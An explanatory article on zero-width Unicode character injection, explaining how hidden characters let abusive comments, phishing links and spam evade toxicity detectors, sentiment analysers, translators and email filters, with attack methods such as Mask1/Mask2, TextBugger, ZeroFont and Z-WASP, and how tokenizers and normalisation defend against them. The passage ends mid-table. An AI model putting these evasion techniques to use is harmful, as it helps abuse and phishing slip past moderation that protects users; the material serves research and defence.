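# Zero-width character injection against commercial text-analysis services

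## Zero-width characters and cloud text services

Zero-width character injection inserts Unicode characters that take up no space on the screen into one or more words of a text, so that people read it as before while software receives something different. A reader sees "I hate this album", but the computer may have stored `I h$a$t$e this album`, where each `$` stands for one hidden character. Pajola and Conti (2021) used this example to introduce the technique in *Fall of Giants*, then tried it on commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft that score, classify or translate text.

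### Stored characters and displayed shapes

Most modern software uses the Unicode standard to represent text. Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. The letter "a" is U+0061. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* chapter of the standard puts the number of available code points at 1,114,112, enough for the world's modern scripts, most historic ones and many symbols.

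Software stores and sends code points as bytes, most often using UTF-8. In UTF-8, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, and any character from U+0800 to U+FFFF, including the zero-width space (U+200B), takes three. So "I hate this album" takes 17 bytes, or 26 with three zero-width spaces added. The two versions don't match in an exact comparison, and an exact search for "hate" in the longer one finds nothing if a zero-width space falls inside that word.

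A code point does not determine what appears on the screen. The font supplies the pictures, called glyphs, and display software chooses which ones to draw for a given run of characters. Characters and glyphs often don't match one to one. The letters "fi" may be drawn as a single joined glyph, and an Arabic letter changes shape with its position in the word. Some characters have no glyph. Most of these are what the standard calls "format" characters, which are invisible but can affect neighbouring characters. They are valid characters, so a file that contains one is not corrupt. They are also permanent, because the Consortium has committed never to remove a character from the standard.

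A zero-width space has neither glyph nor width, unlike an ordinary space, which is also invisible but has a width. That width makes the ordinary space a blank glyph, and a user can select it with the mouse.

When a program does not support a letter, the Unicode Consortium recommends showing a visible substitute, such as an empty box, so that the reader knows something is there. For an unsupported joining character, it recommends showing nothing, because the character's only visible effects are on the letters around it and a program that cannot produce those effects has nothing to draw. The Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* recommends that software hide all five of the characters described below when it does not support them, as software that supports them already does.

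The difference between stored and displayed text also causes problems outside language processing. *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) proposed a Unicode working group after reports that programmers could approve malicious code because the text in memory differed from what they saw. Its examples of misleading characters include the zero-width space.

### What the characters are for

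Five characters come up most often. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* gives each one a specific job.

| Code point | Name | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| U+200B | Zero-width space | Marks a place where a word or line may break, in scripts without visible spaces |
| U+200C | Zero-width non-joiner | Keeps two neighbouring letters from connecting |
| U+200D | Zero-width joiner | Calls for a connected form of neighbouring characters |
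| U+2060 | Word joiner | Forbids a line break at that point |
| U+FEFF | Zero-width no-break space | Marks byte order at the start of a file; formerly did the word joiner's job |

Pajola and Conti mistakenly call U+200C the zero-width joiner, which is U+200D; U+200C is the zero-width non-joiner. This makes little difference to their argument because both characters are invisible between most Latin letters, but they have opposite functions in the scripts that use them.

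Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese are written without visible spaces between words. A writer or a program can place U+200B at a word boundary to mark where software may start a new line. The word joiner prevents a line break where it is placed, such as before the plus sign in "base+delta".

The joiner and non-joiner matter most in scripts whose letters connect. Persian uses the Arabic script, where letters normally link, but writers must sometimes break a link that software would otherwise draw. Iran's national character standard calls the non-joiner a "pseudo space" and the joiner a "pseudo connection". In Indic scripts, two consecutive consonants can merge into a single shape. A joiner in the right position produces a half-form of the first consonant, while a non-joiner prevents the merger.

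Emoji have made the joiner common far beyond those scripts. The family emoji, for instance, consists of four people linked by three joiners, seven code points in all. Software that doesn't support the sequence may draw four people side by side instead of a single picture. terminfo-dev's *Emoji ZWJ sequences (2 cols)* (2026) compared 12 terminal programs, the text windows in which programmers type commands, and found that 7 drew the single picture.

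The standard also recommends that software such as spell-checkers and search functions ordinarily filter out joiners and non-joiners before looking for a match, though this can erase a real distinction in some scripts, notably the Indic ones. It recommends ignoring the word joiner except when breaking lines. A toxicity detector that followed this advice would treat "hate" with joiners inside it as "hate".

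U+200B is a harder case because it officially marks a spot where one word may end and another begin, so splitting `ha$te` into two words, "ha" and "te", has some basis in a literal reading of the standard. The problem is the character's position in the middle of an English word, where an honest writer has little reason to put it.

### How invisible is invisible?

Whether a character is invisible depends on the program and font displaying it, so a count of invisible characters depends on which programs were tested. The most useful count comes from Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*. They wanted hidden marks that would let writers find out whether someone had trained a language model on their documents. They displayed each of the 235 code points in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories in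 a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. They kept the 130 that neither drew a glyph, as the Arabic number sign U+0600 does, nor disturbed the layout, as U+202E does by reversing the direction of the text after it.

Li and colleagues do not claim that these 130 are invisible everywhere, and their tests with PDF files support that caution. Only 20 of the 130 both stayed invisible and could still be extracted by a script with the font DejaVuSans, and only 2 with Helvetica. When the text was copied by hand, two viewers preserved all 20, Acrobat Reader preserved 6, and Firefox preserved none.

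The characters survived far better on web pages. Li and colleagues placed all 130 in posts or documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and recovered every one, although LinkedIn and Reddit had converted many of them to an escaped form in the page's source code. This result matters more for injection, since a comment on a website is a much more likely target than a PDF. The test covered four sites and showed only that the characters survive publication. A site could keep the characters in the published post but strip them from the copy it sends to a moderation service.

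An inserted character can also have visible effects on an ordinary screen. A zero-width space permits a line break, so a word near the right-hand margin may split in two without a hyphen. Software that spreads letters out to fill a line may add a gap at the insertion. A hidden character between a letter and its separately encoded accent can make a dotted circle appear. Many editors can also show hidden characters. A moderator who suspects an insertion can find it quite easily, but most readers of a comment have no reason to look.

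### What a cloud text service sells

A cloud text service is a language-processing model that customers query over the internet without seeing its internals. The customer's program sends a text, the service returns an answer, and the customer pays by the number of queries. Pajola and Conti use the industry's term, machine-learning-as-a-service. These services appeal to customers because they don't have to build the model themselves. Pajola and Conti give the example of a translation system that Google presented in 2016, which needed 26 million pairs of English and French sentences and six days of training on 96 graphics processors.

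Text-analysis services return different kinds of output. A translator returns a sentence in another language. A sentiment analyser rates how positive or negative a text is, which a company might use to sort through thousands of product reviews. A toxicity detector returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a comment is to be abusive. Google's Perspective, the best-known toxicity detector, gives separate scores for several qualities, including toxicity, profanity and flirtation. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

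Discourse, which makes software for online forums, offered a plugin that sent posts and private messages to Perspective and compared the scores with thresholds that the forum's administrator had set. The plugin asked authors to confirm before publishing a post that scored above one threshold, and it flagged posts that scored above another for a human moderator. The administrator could also choose between two versions of the detector. The standard version, at its default settings, would flag a friendly message containing a swear word, while the "severe toxicity" version would not.

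Thresholds make small changes in a score matter. Suppose a forum sends every comment that scores above 0.90 to a moderator. A comment that scores 0.93 is flagged, but the same comment at 0.88 is not, although that score still means abuse is very likely. Someone trying to get past the filter may therefore need to lower the score by only a few hundredths. A large drop that leaves the score above 0.90 has no practical effect.

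### From text to numbers

A model computes with numbers, so a service has to convert text to numbers before the model can process it. Pajola and Conti describe a pipeline of four stages. The first is the document, which may be a tweet, a web page or a PDF. The second, preprocessing, cleans the text. It may strip formatting codes, drop very common words such as "the", or reduce "books" to "book". The third stage, which they call indexing, converts the remaining text to numbers. The fourth stage, the model, uses those numbers to produce a score or a translation.

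A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a model processes. A token may be a word, a single character or, in most current language models, something in between. Pajola and Conti count tokenization as part of preprocessing.

A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it has entries for. Developers set this list when they train the model, usually by keeping the most frequent tokens and leaving out rare ones. The word-based neural networks that Pajola and Conti trained for their own experiments had vocabularies limited to 25,000 entries.

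Once a service has a vocabulary, it can convert text to numbers simply by counting words. If the vocabulary contains only "hello" and "there", "hello there" becomes [1, 1] and "hello hello" becomes [2, 0]. Another method keeps the order of the words by giving each one its own row, with a 1 in that word's vocabulary position and zeros elsewhere. Neural networks generally use a third method, which represents each token as a long list of decimal numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that "dog" ends up closer to "cat" than to "hello". All of these methods start by looking up the token in the vocabulary, and an inserted character can make the lookup fail.

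A model replaces every unit missing from its vocabulary with the same placeholder, the unknown token, often written "UNK". A translation model with neither name in its vocabulary receives "Liam meets Noel" as "UNK meets UNK", which doesn't identify who met whom. Developers knew about this problem long before anyone exploited it deliberately. Some systems discard unfamiliar units instead, so the effect of a hidden character depends a good deal on the service's tokenizer.

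An evasion attack changes the input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong output. For a model F and an input x, the attacker looks for a small change ε such that F(x + ε) differs from F(x). The attack leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

Small changes are easier to hide in images than in text. An attacker can add a tiny amount to the brightness of every pixel in a photograph without anyone noticing, but changing a text means adding, removing or replacing whole characters or words, which readers tend to spot. Garbling "hate" badly enough to fool a classifier may also make the sentence meaningless to the person it was aimed at. Earlier attacks on text therefore had to limit their changes. Zero-width characters largely remove this limit, because on an ordinary screen a word containing ten of them usually looks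 the same as a word containing one.

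## What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Someone who hides zero-width characters in a message wants people to read it and automated checks to miss it. They are typically an ordinary user of a website or an email account, with full control over the text but no access to the software that will check it. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) assumes much the same attacker for hate speech, one who may change the text in any way that preserves its meaning but cannot look inside the detector.

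### Different services, different goals

In the most obvious case, the writer of an abusive comment wants a toxicity detector to give it a low score, so that the site publishes it and takes no action against the writer's account. An attacker targeting a sentiment analyser wants to make a negative text look less negative.

An attacker who targets a translation service wants to spoil its output. A moderator who receives a comment in an unfamiliar language may run it through such a service and judge the result. When Pajola and Conti put hidden characters inside "I wanna kill you", Google Translate turned it into the Italian "ti voglio bene", an affectionate "I love you". An Italian moderator who relied on that translation would have approved a threat.

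A phisher, who sends fake emails to steal passwords, wants a link that the filter fails to match with its list of dangerous sites but that still works when the recipient clicks on it. Other attackers want to stop search software from finding a document. Pajola and Conti suggest that terrorists could use hidden characters to hide their web pages from software that scans the web for extremist material, while sympathisers who have the address read the pages normally. Hidden characters can also affect ordinary search engines.

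Some people have non-abusive reasons to inject zero-width characters. IBM sold services that inferred a writer's emotions or personality from their posts, and Pajola and Conti also consider a user who wants to hide those things.

### When a lower score is an evasion

Pajola and Conti counted an attack as successful if the hidden characters affected a service's performance in any way. That definition suited their question of whether the services had a weakness at all, but it is too broad for judging whether an abusive comment would get through. If a platform acts on scores above a threshold t, the original comment's score s and the altered comment's score s′ must satisfy s > t ≥ s′, and readers must still be able to understand the altered comment.

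Tests with visible misspellings show how much an attacker's success depends on the threshold. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine phrases and brought every one down to a toxicity score of 0.20 or less. When Gröndahl and colleagues tried the same alterations in 2018, Google had updated Perspective and the drops were much smaller, with the average score falling from 0.94 to 0.72. A site that acted on scores above 0.85 would have caught all nine original phrases, which scored at least 0.88, but missed seven of the altered versions. With a threshold of 0.60 it would have missed two, and with 0.40 only one.

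Some texts also get past a classifier without hidden characters. In Pajola and Conti's tests on models they trained themselves, the success rate includes negative tweets that the model already classified as positive before the injection. The hidden characters therefore caused fewer evasions than the reported rate suggests.

What a writer gains from evasion also depends on what the platform does with comments that score above its threshold. According to *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), Google's code repository included advice against using Perspective for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". On a site that follows this advice, a high score only sends a comment to a human moderator, so evasion keeps the comment out of the moderator's queue. If moderators read every comment anyway, the writer gains nothing from a lower score.

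A translation has no comparable threshold. The attack works if the moderator reaches the wrong conclusion, and a fluent mistranslation is more likely to cause that than a garbled one. If the translation is garbled, the moderator may ask a colleague who knows the language.

### Earlier attacks with visible misspellings

Hosseini and colleagues worked with Perspective's public demonstration page, which returned a toxicity score for any phrase a visitor typed. Their attacker needs only this score, not access to the model, and tries different changes to the abusive words in a phrase until the score has fallen far enough. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one phrase's score from 84% to 20%, and changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%.

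The attempts were necessary because Perspective handled random misspellings fairly well. But a change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build up a dictionary of useful misspellings and need fewer queries over time. The changes made the text only slightly harder to read, but readers could easily notice them, as in "st.upid".

Gröndahl and colleagues altered hateful texts using fixed rules instead of trial and error, then tested the results on seven classifiers from earlier research. The rules swapped letters in the middle of words, replaced letters with digits, added or removed spaces, or appended harmless words. Only one variant required knowledge of the training data, namely which words were common in its non-hateful examples.

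The most effective attack by Gröndahl and colleagues removed all the spaces from a text and added the word "love" at the end. They measured the damage with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses hate speech or flags innocent text. Scores dropped to 0.01 or less for the five classifiers that worked with whole words, and from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55 for the two that worked with characters. On Perspective, the attack brought all nine of Hosseini's phrases below 0.40, the upper limit for its label "unlikely to be considered toxic". The attack also made the text much harder to read, since the reader had to pick the words out of one long string. Gröndahl and colleagues accepted this because they thought the attacker mainly wants to get the message across, even if the target has to make an effort.

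One of their weaker attacks, which is closer to zero-width injection, split each content word in two with an ordinary space, as in "ha te". This lowered the F1 score of one word-based classifier from 0.69 to 0.08 and another from 0.70 to 0.42, but left both character-based classifiers at 0.75. Pajola and Conti, who both worked on that study, use a similar split in their 2021 technique, but the reader cannot see it. An example is `ha$te`, where `$` stands for a zero-width character.

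Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, turned the search for good misspellings into an automatic procedure and aimed it at commercial services. Their program, TextBugger, first sends each sentence of a text to the service separately, to find the ones that contribute most to the verdict. It then measures the importance of each word w in those sentences by leaving it out:

C(w) = F(text) − F(text without w)

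Starting with the most important word, the program tries up to five changes: adding a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and replacing the word with a closely related one. It keeps whichever change most lowers the service's confidence in its original label, such as "negative", then moves on to the next word. It stops when the label flips or the text's meaning has changed too much.

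On film reviews, TextBugger flipped the label in every case for Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment analysers, in 97.1% of cases for IBM's and in 70.1% for Google's. It changed only 1.2% of the words on average for Amazon and 8.6% for IBM. Flipping a label is a stricter measure of success than lowering a score, so these results are strong evidence that the services of that time were vulnerable. Human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts.

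*ReinforceBug* (2021) disputes that TextBugger's changes are so inconspicuous. In its comparison, TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average and damaged nearly 98% of the web addresses in a set of Twitter messages. *ReinforceBug* presents a rival method and tested TextBugger on different texts and models, so its figures do not refute those for film reviews. But the damaged links are a serious objection for phishing, since a broken link is useless to the phisher.

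### Attacking without queries

TextBugger and Hosseini's method query the target to choose a few visible changes that will have a large effect. Li, Ji and colleagues showed that this choice matters by testing three types of classifier that they ran themselves. Changing a random 10% of the words flipped the label less than 3% of the time, while a version of TextBugger with access to the models' internals succeeded at least 80% of the time with about the same number of changes or fewer.

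The attacker doesn't need to limit the number of hidden characters, so they can alter every word that might look suspicious. Pajola and Conti used a free sentiment analyser to choose which words to alter, rather than querying the commercial services they were about to test. They had no prior knowledge of those services' models.

Attacking without queries saves money, because commercial services limit free use, as Li, Ji and colleagues point out. It also avoids a defence suggested by Hosseini and colleagues, which is to temporarily block users who repeatedly fail to get a comment past the filter. A user who posts a single altered comment gives the site no series of failures to detect. But this user has to guess the threshold and whether the service discards hidden characters, and may find out that a guess was wrong only when the comment fails to appear.

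Even if the attacker guesses well, the attack works only if the zero-width characters reach the checking software. A website may strip them when the user posts, or from the copy it sends for checking, and those in an SMS must get through a phone network. They must also stay invisible in whatever program the reader uses.

The attacker also has little control over the resulting error. Pajola and Conti could disrupt the translation of their threat, but they could not choose "I love you" as the result. Against a classifier, the attacker can likewise make the correct label less likely but cannot choose which label replaces it. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a lower toxicity score, but it makes the technique poorly suited to producing a particular false translation.

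Hidden characters do not change what people see. An insult therefore reaches its target intact, but the target can report it, and the moderator who opens the report can read it too. On a site with an active reporting system, the attacker may gain only the time between the post and the first report. That may be long enough for a phishing email, which can succeed with a single click.

### Precedents in email

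Spammers had to keep their messages readable long before commercial toxicity detectors existed. In 2002 a member of the mailing list for the spam filter SpamBayes asked what would happen if spammers scattered spaces and dots through their words. Peters (2002), in *Introducing myself*, replied that spammers wouldn't do this, because harder-to-read messages get fewer responses.

Spammers soon had a way around this. Virus Bulletin's *The Black Hole* (2003) describes emails that broke up words with spaces set at font size zero. These were ordinary spaces rather than Unicode's zero-width characters, but the recipient saw an intact word in both cases. By March 2004, Wilton had asked the developers of SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, to make it ignore invisible text (*RFE*, 2004).

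In 2018, the email security company Avanan reported that phishers were using the trick against Microsoft's Office 365 and gave it a new name, ZeroFont. According to The Hacker News, the phishers inserted text at font size zero among the words that a filter looks for, such as "Microsoft". The filter processed the hidden text along with the visible text and failed to recognise emails impersonating Microsoft.

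A test that August shows how such a change can lower a message's score in SpamAssassin, which adds up points for suspicious features and, in this test, flagged a message at 5.0. Zaidi (2018), in *Bypassing Phishing Filters*, took a phishing email that scored 5.4 and inserted empty formatting tags into its suspicious words. SpamAssassin still matched the words, and the score stayed at 5.4. He then replaced vowels with homoglyphs, characters that look the same but have different code points. Two rules for suspicious phrases no longer applied, and the score fell to 2.8. The score crossed the threshold, so this was an evasion in the strict sense, although the original email was only 0.4 points above it. Zaidi did not test zero-width characters.

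Zero-width characters appeared in a large spam campaign in the first week of November 2018. LevelBlue's *Spam Masters of Extortion, Illusion and Evasion* describes the emails, whose senders claimed to have compromising videos of the recipient and demanded payment in bitcoin. The senders put zero-width non-joiners between the letters of words, and white text on a white background between the words. Selecting the message with the mouse revealed the white text in some email programs, but not in Outlook. In an undated Sophos Community post, *Block mail w/expression filter*, an administrator reports trying several patterns to catch the word "bitcoin" in a similar email, none of which blocked it. The email text quoted in the post has hidden characters between its letters, which probably explains why.

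At about the same time, phishers began using the technique on links. Avanan named this attack Z-WASP and reported it to Microsoft on November 10, 2018. The phishers placed zero-width non-joiners in the middle of a malicious web address in the email's underlying code. Office 365 did not recognise the result as a web address, so it neither checked the site's reputation nor applied Safe Links, which checks a link again when the recipient clicks it. The recipient saw a normal-looking link that led to a fake login page, in one case imitating Chase Bank. Microsoft had fixed the problem by January 9, 2019.

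Avanan, which sells protection against attacks Microsoft misses, says that attackers tried this on more than 90% of its Office 365 customers. The figure covers only Avanan's own customers, and it counts attempts rather than emails delivered or links clicked. The evidence for the flaw itself is better, since Avanan demonstrated it by sending the same malicious link to an Office 365 inbox with and without the hidden characters.

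A week after Microsoft's fix, *Normalise zero-width spaces in urls* (Stakhov, 2019) added handling for these characters in URLs to Rspamd, another open-source filter. A related Rspamd change, *Ignore and mark invisible spaces*, removes zero-width spaces from the text it analyses and marks the message as containing bad Unicode. A spammer who inserts them therefore risks drawing attention to an email that might otherwise have passed.

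Phishers still use hidden characters. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks, calls them quite common in the body of phishing emails, though unusual in subject lines. In June 2026, the detection rule in Sublime Security's *Body* (2026) targeted emails about student loans with invisible characters scattered among the digits. In August, a second rule, *Callback phishing* (2026), targeted emails that contain a phone number and at least 20 zero-width no-break spaces. Such emails ask the victim to call a number, so they may contain no link for a filter to check.

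## How an invisible character changes what the model receives

The effect of a hidden character depends on what a service does to the text before its model receives it.

### The condition for an attack

Let x be the original text and x′ the altered one. Let R stand for the display, P for the preprocessing that cleans the text, and I for the indexing stage that converts it to numbers. The attack needs both of these:

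R(x) = R(x′)

I(P(x)) ≠ I(P(x′))

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) counts a change as imperceptible if software that follows the Unicode standard draws the original and altered text identically, or if the difference is too slight for an average reader to notice. Zero-width characters usually meet the first condition, while homoglyphs often meet only the second, looser one.

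The characters must also remain in the text until it reaches the reader. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports an end-to-end test with text messages, in which hidden characters arrived intact over both SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. The altered messages looked identical on Android and iOS phones.

The second line can fail at either P or I. If the preprocessing deletes every hidden character, P(x′) is the same as P(x), so the model receives the same numbers as it would for the original and the attack fails, however fragile the model is. The deletion has to happen before the program looks up words, because otherwise the lookup will already have failed to find "hate". Replacing the hidden character with an ordinary space doesn't work either, because "ha te" still isn't "hate".

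Both lines can hold even when the attack fails, because a model may receive different numbers and still return the same label, or a score only a hundredth lower. The condition shows where an attack is possible, but measuring its effect requires testing the model. It also shows why a better model is not necessarily safer. Pajola and Conti point out that most earlier attacks on text exploited weaknesses in what a model had learned, whereas theirs interferes with the stage before the model. Even a classifier that has learned that "hate" is negative will not detect the word if it never reaches the model.

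### Whole words and single characters

Pajola and Conti use the sentence "I hate this album" to work through four simple designs. Their experiments insert hidden characters in two patterns. Mask1 puts one in the middle of a word, as in `ha$te`, and Mask2 puts one between every two adjacent letters, as in `h$a$t$e`. If the vocabulary has no entry for the hidden character, the word "hate" reaches the model as follows.

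| Design | `ha$te` | `h$a$t$e` |
|---|---|---|
| Word vocabulary with an unknown token | UNK | UNK |
| Word vocabulary that drops unknown words | nothing | nothing |
| Character vocabulary with an unknown token | h, a, UNK, t, e | h, UNK, a, UNK, t, UNK, e |
| Character vocabulary that drops unknown characters | h, a, t, e | h, a, t, e |

With a word vocabulary, the program looks up each word as a whole string. A single hidden character inside "hate" makes it a different string, which almost certainly never appeared in the training data, so the lookup fails. Adding two more hidden characters doesn't change this result, so Mask2 should be no more effective than Mask1.

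Suppose a service counts words and its vocabulary is [I, hate, this, album]. The sentence "I hate this album" becomes [1, 1, 1, 1]. If the service drops unknown words, the same sentence with a hidden character inside "hate" becomes [1, 0, 1, 1], the same as "I this album", which contains nothing negative. The attacker has in effect deleted "hate" from the text the service analyzes, though readers still see it. If every word contained a hidden character, the counts would all be zero, as they would for an empty text.

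If the vocabulary has a fifth entry for unknown words, the altered sentence becomes [1, 0, 1, 1, 1]. The last 1 records that some other word was present, but not which one. This may not help a sentiment analyser much, because during training the same unknown token stood for thousands of rare names, typing errors and slang words, in both positive and negative texts. A translation system must still produce a sentence. Some systems copy unknown words from the input into the output, as Boucher and colleagues note, which helps with a surname but not with a verb.

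A character vocabulary is much smaller, because about a hundred entries can cover English letters, digits and punctuation. All the letters of "hate" remain in order, with placeholders between them. The amount of noise depends on the pattern, because Mask1 adds one placeholder to each targeted word and Mask2 adds three to a four-letter word. Mask2 should therefore do more damage here, although a model that learned from messy text may tolerate some of the noise.

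The last design should be immune because the program drops the hidden characters, leaving h, a, t and e as the same four units as before. The second half of the condition is therefore not met.

### Subword tokenizers

The tokenizers of most current language models keep common words whole and split rarer ones into pieces. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. A word as common as "hate" usually becomes one token.

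A hidden character in the middle prevents that match, so `ha$te` breaks into something like "ha", the hidden character and "te". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a Turkish example of how a small error can change the way text is split. If the space is left out of "gün sayısı" ("day count"), the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 divides the result into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The second piece combines the last letter of one word with the first letter of the next.

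According to Boucher and colleagues, a hidden character between words adds an unknown token but leaves the words on either side intact, while one inside a word can also split it into shorter words. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applies the same attacks to systems that check claims against evidence, similarly reports that the altered tokens become either the unknown token or "incorrect sub-words". These sub-words can be worse than an unknown token because they may have meanings of their own.

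Boucher and colleagues inserted hidden characters into "And I think about my father" and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is an exact match. As the number of hidden characters rose from one to five, the score fell from 100 to 19.3 and then to 0.9. The insertions split "about" and "father" to leave "bout" and "fat", as in `a$bout` and `fat$her`, where `$` marks a hidden character. Because both fragments are English words, a translation system can translate them fluently but wrongly, whereas an unknown token would have given it no word to misread.

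BLEU exaggerates the damage in a sentence this short. The score depends on runs of up to four words shared with the reference, and a six-word translation contains only three runs of four. One wrong word in the third or fourth position breaks all three. A single bad word can therefore lower the score to 19.3, even though a reader might still understand the translation. A translation that scores 0.9 shares almost nothing with the reference.

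### What cleaning and normalization remove

A subword tokenizer receives the hidden character only if earlier text cleaning leaves it in. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and developers have adapted for many classification tasks, is a good example because its tokenizer code is public.

Hugging Face (2018), a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, published a version in Python. The code first cleans the text, then splits it at spaces and punctuation. For each word, it finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what remains, and so on to the end. "Unaffable" becomes "un", "##aff" and "##able", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. If at any point no entry fits, the code discards the pieces it has found and returns one unknown token for the whole word.

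If a hidden character got through the cleaning and had no entry in the vocabulary, the code would match "ha" in `ha$te`, fail at the hidden character and return the unknown token. BERT would then be as vulnerable as a model with a simple word vocabulary, even though its subwords are meant to handle unfamiliar words.

In practice the character doesn't normally get that far. Hugging Face's newer code, in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, starts by deleting "control" characters, which it defines to also include format characters, unassigned code points and those reserved for private use. U+200B, U+200C and U+200D are all format characters, so this step turns `h$a$t$e` back into "hate", and P(x′) equals P(x). A developer can switch the step off, but it is on by default. This deletion probably explains why Boucher and colleagues found that invisible characters had no effect on two models from the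 BERT family.

The same model can be less well protected in other software. In *BertNormalizer.cs*, part of Microsoft's code for the same job, a check in the cleaning loop removes characters whose category is "control". Microsoft's programming framework puts the three zero-width characters in a separate category, "format", so this check misses them. Unless another line in the loop removes them, moving a BERT classifier to Microsoft's tokenizer could make it vulnerable even though the model itself hasn't changed.

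It is harder to tell what SentencePiece, an open-source tokenizer that many translation and language models use, does with a zero-width character. By default it applies a rule called nmt_nfkc, which SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* describes as the Unicode normalization form NFKC with some additional treatment of spaces. The documentation doesn't list the characters that receive this treatment and refers developers to a comparison of two data files for the details. If the rule deletes the zero-width character, the tokenizer receives "hate". If the rule turns it into a space, the tokenizer receives "ha te", the same split that Gröndahl and colleagues made with a visible space in 2018. If the rule leaves it in place, the result depends on whether the vocabulary has an entry for it.

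Developers can also replace SentencePiece's default rules with an "identity" setting, which leaves the text unchanged, or with custom rules, which can delete chosen characters. SentencePiece stores these rules in the model file, so they apply wherever that file is used. Two services that use SentencePiece may therefore treat the same hidden character differently.

NFKC normalization does not remove zero-width characters. It gives equivalent texts the same stored form by replacing many variant characters with ordinary equivalents, such as a full-width "A" with a standard "A". U+200B, U+200C and U+200D have no such equivalents, so NFKC leaves them in place. Programmers who want to normalize text and remove these characters need two steps. For example, *sqry-nl 9.0.6*, a small search tool on docs.rs, has one function for NFKC and another that strips zero-width characters.

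NFKC works well against decorative Unicode letters, the kind people use to imitate bold or circled type. When Altıntaş and colleagues tested language models on text in these letters, accuracy fell by an average of 53% relative to plain text, but by only 11% for the model whose tokenizer applied NFKC. Decorative letters have plain equivalents, so this result gives no reason to expect the same protection against characters that have none.

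### Byte-level tokenizers

A byte-level tokenizer avoids unknown tokens. Unicode text is stored as bytes, and each byte has one of 256 values, so a vocabulary with an entry for each value can represent any text. ByT5, a Google model of this type, has a vocabulary of 259 tokens.

ByT5 splits "hate" into four tokens and each zero-width character into three, so `ha$te` becomes seven tokens and `h$a$t$e` becomes thirteen. The attack remains possible because the model receives a different token sequence. But the four letters keep the same tokens in the same order, as they would with a character vocabulary, and every added token could have appeared in the model's training data.

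Altıntaş and colleagues set out to measure how much the tokenizer matters on its own. They trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, training budget and sources of text, and gave each one a different existing tokenizer. They then asked the models easy questions, such as one that begins "The capital of France is", in five languages. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that real users might, and some of the alterations involved stray zero-width characters. The result is a relative drop in accuracy:

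drop = (A − A′) / A

A is the accuracy on the original questions and A′ is the accuracy on the altered ones. On a test with zero-width characters, ByT5's drop was −0.11, so its accuracy rose by 11%. This doesn't show that hidden characters help, because the benchmark has only 40 base questions in each language and a gain of this size may come from just a few answers. It does suggest that a byte-level model can handle such characters without losing accuracy, at least when nobody has placed them to do harm.

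ByT5 needs more tokens per word than any of the other 13 models, and longer inputs take more computation. Many developers compromise with byte fallback, which adds the 256 byte values to an ordinary subword vocabulary. Common words remain single tokens, and the tokenizer uses bytes for anything it cannot otherwise represent. A hidden character then becomes three byte tokens, or a single token if it was common enough in the tokenizer's training data.

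A model can be vulnerable even if its tokenizer never produces an unknown token. Facebook's RoBERTa, which can predict whether two sentences contradict each other, builds its subwords from bytes and has a valid entry for every byte it receives. When Boucher and colleagues gave it "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud", it assigned a 99.8% probability to a contradiction. After they inserted five zero-width spaces, the probability fell to 0.3%, because the spaces broke up familiar words and surrounded them with tokens that rarely appear there. This result is close to a worst case, since they used an automated search to place the characters.

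It is also unclear whether larger models avoid the problem. Altıntaş and colleagues trained three models of different sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The average drop across all the alterations was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion. Most of those alterations were visible, such as misspellings, so the evidence on hidden characters is indirect. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) found that large language models do register zero-width characters in their input.

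### A test on six classifiers

Pajola and Conti tested their account of the four designs on models they built themselves before trying the commercial services. They used Sentiment140, a collection of 1.6 million tweets, half labelled positive and half negative. They trained six classifiers on 70% of the tweets, used 10% to tune them and kept 20% for testing.

Two of the six were linear classifiers, which give each term a weight and add up the results. One used runs of one to three words as its terms, and the other used runs of one to five characters. The other four were recurrent neural networks, which process a text one unit at a time and carry information from each unit to the next. Two worked with words and two with characters, and in each pair one network replaced unfamiliar units with an unknown token while the other dropped them. All six used the same preprocessing, which removed hashtags,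 user names and web addresses but not zero-width characters.

The test set contained 160,000 negative tweets. Pajola and Conti altered only the negative words, which they found with the same sentiment analyser as in their commercial tests. They discarded tweets in which the analyser found no negative words, which left about 75,000. The table gives the percentage of the remaining tweets that each classifier labelled positive.

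| Classifier | Original | Mask1 | Mask2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, characters, drops unknowns | 12.06 | 22.15 | 29.63 |
| Linear, words, drops unknowns | 14.94 | 20.88 | 27.12 |
| Recurrent, characters, drops unknowns | 5.27 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
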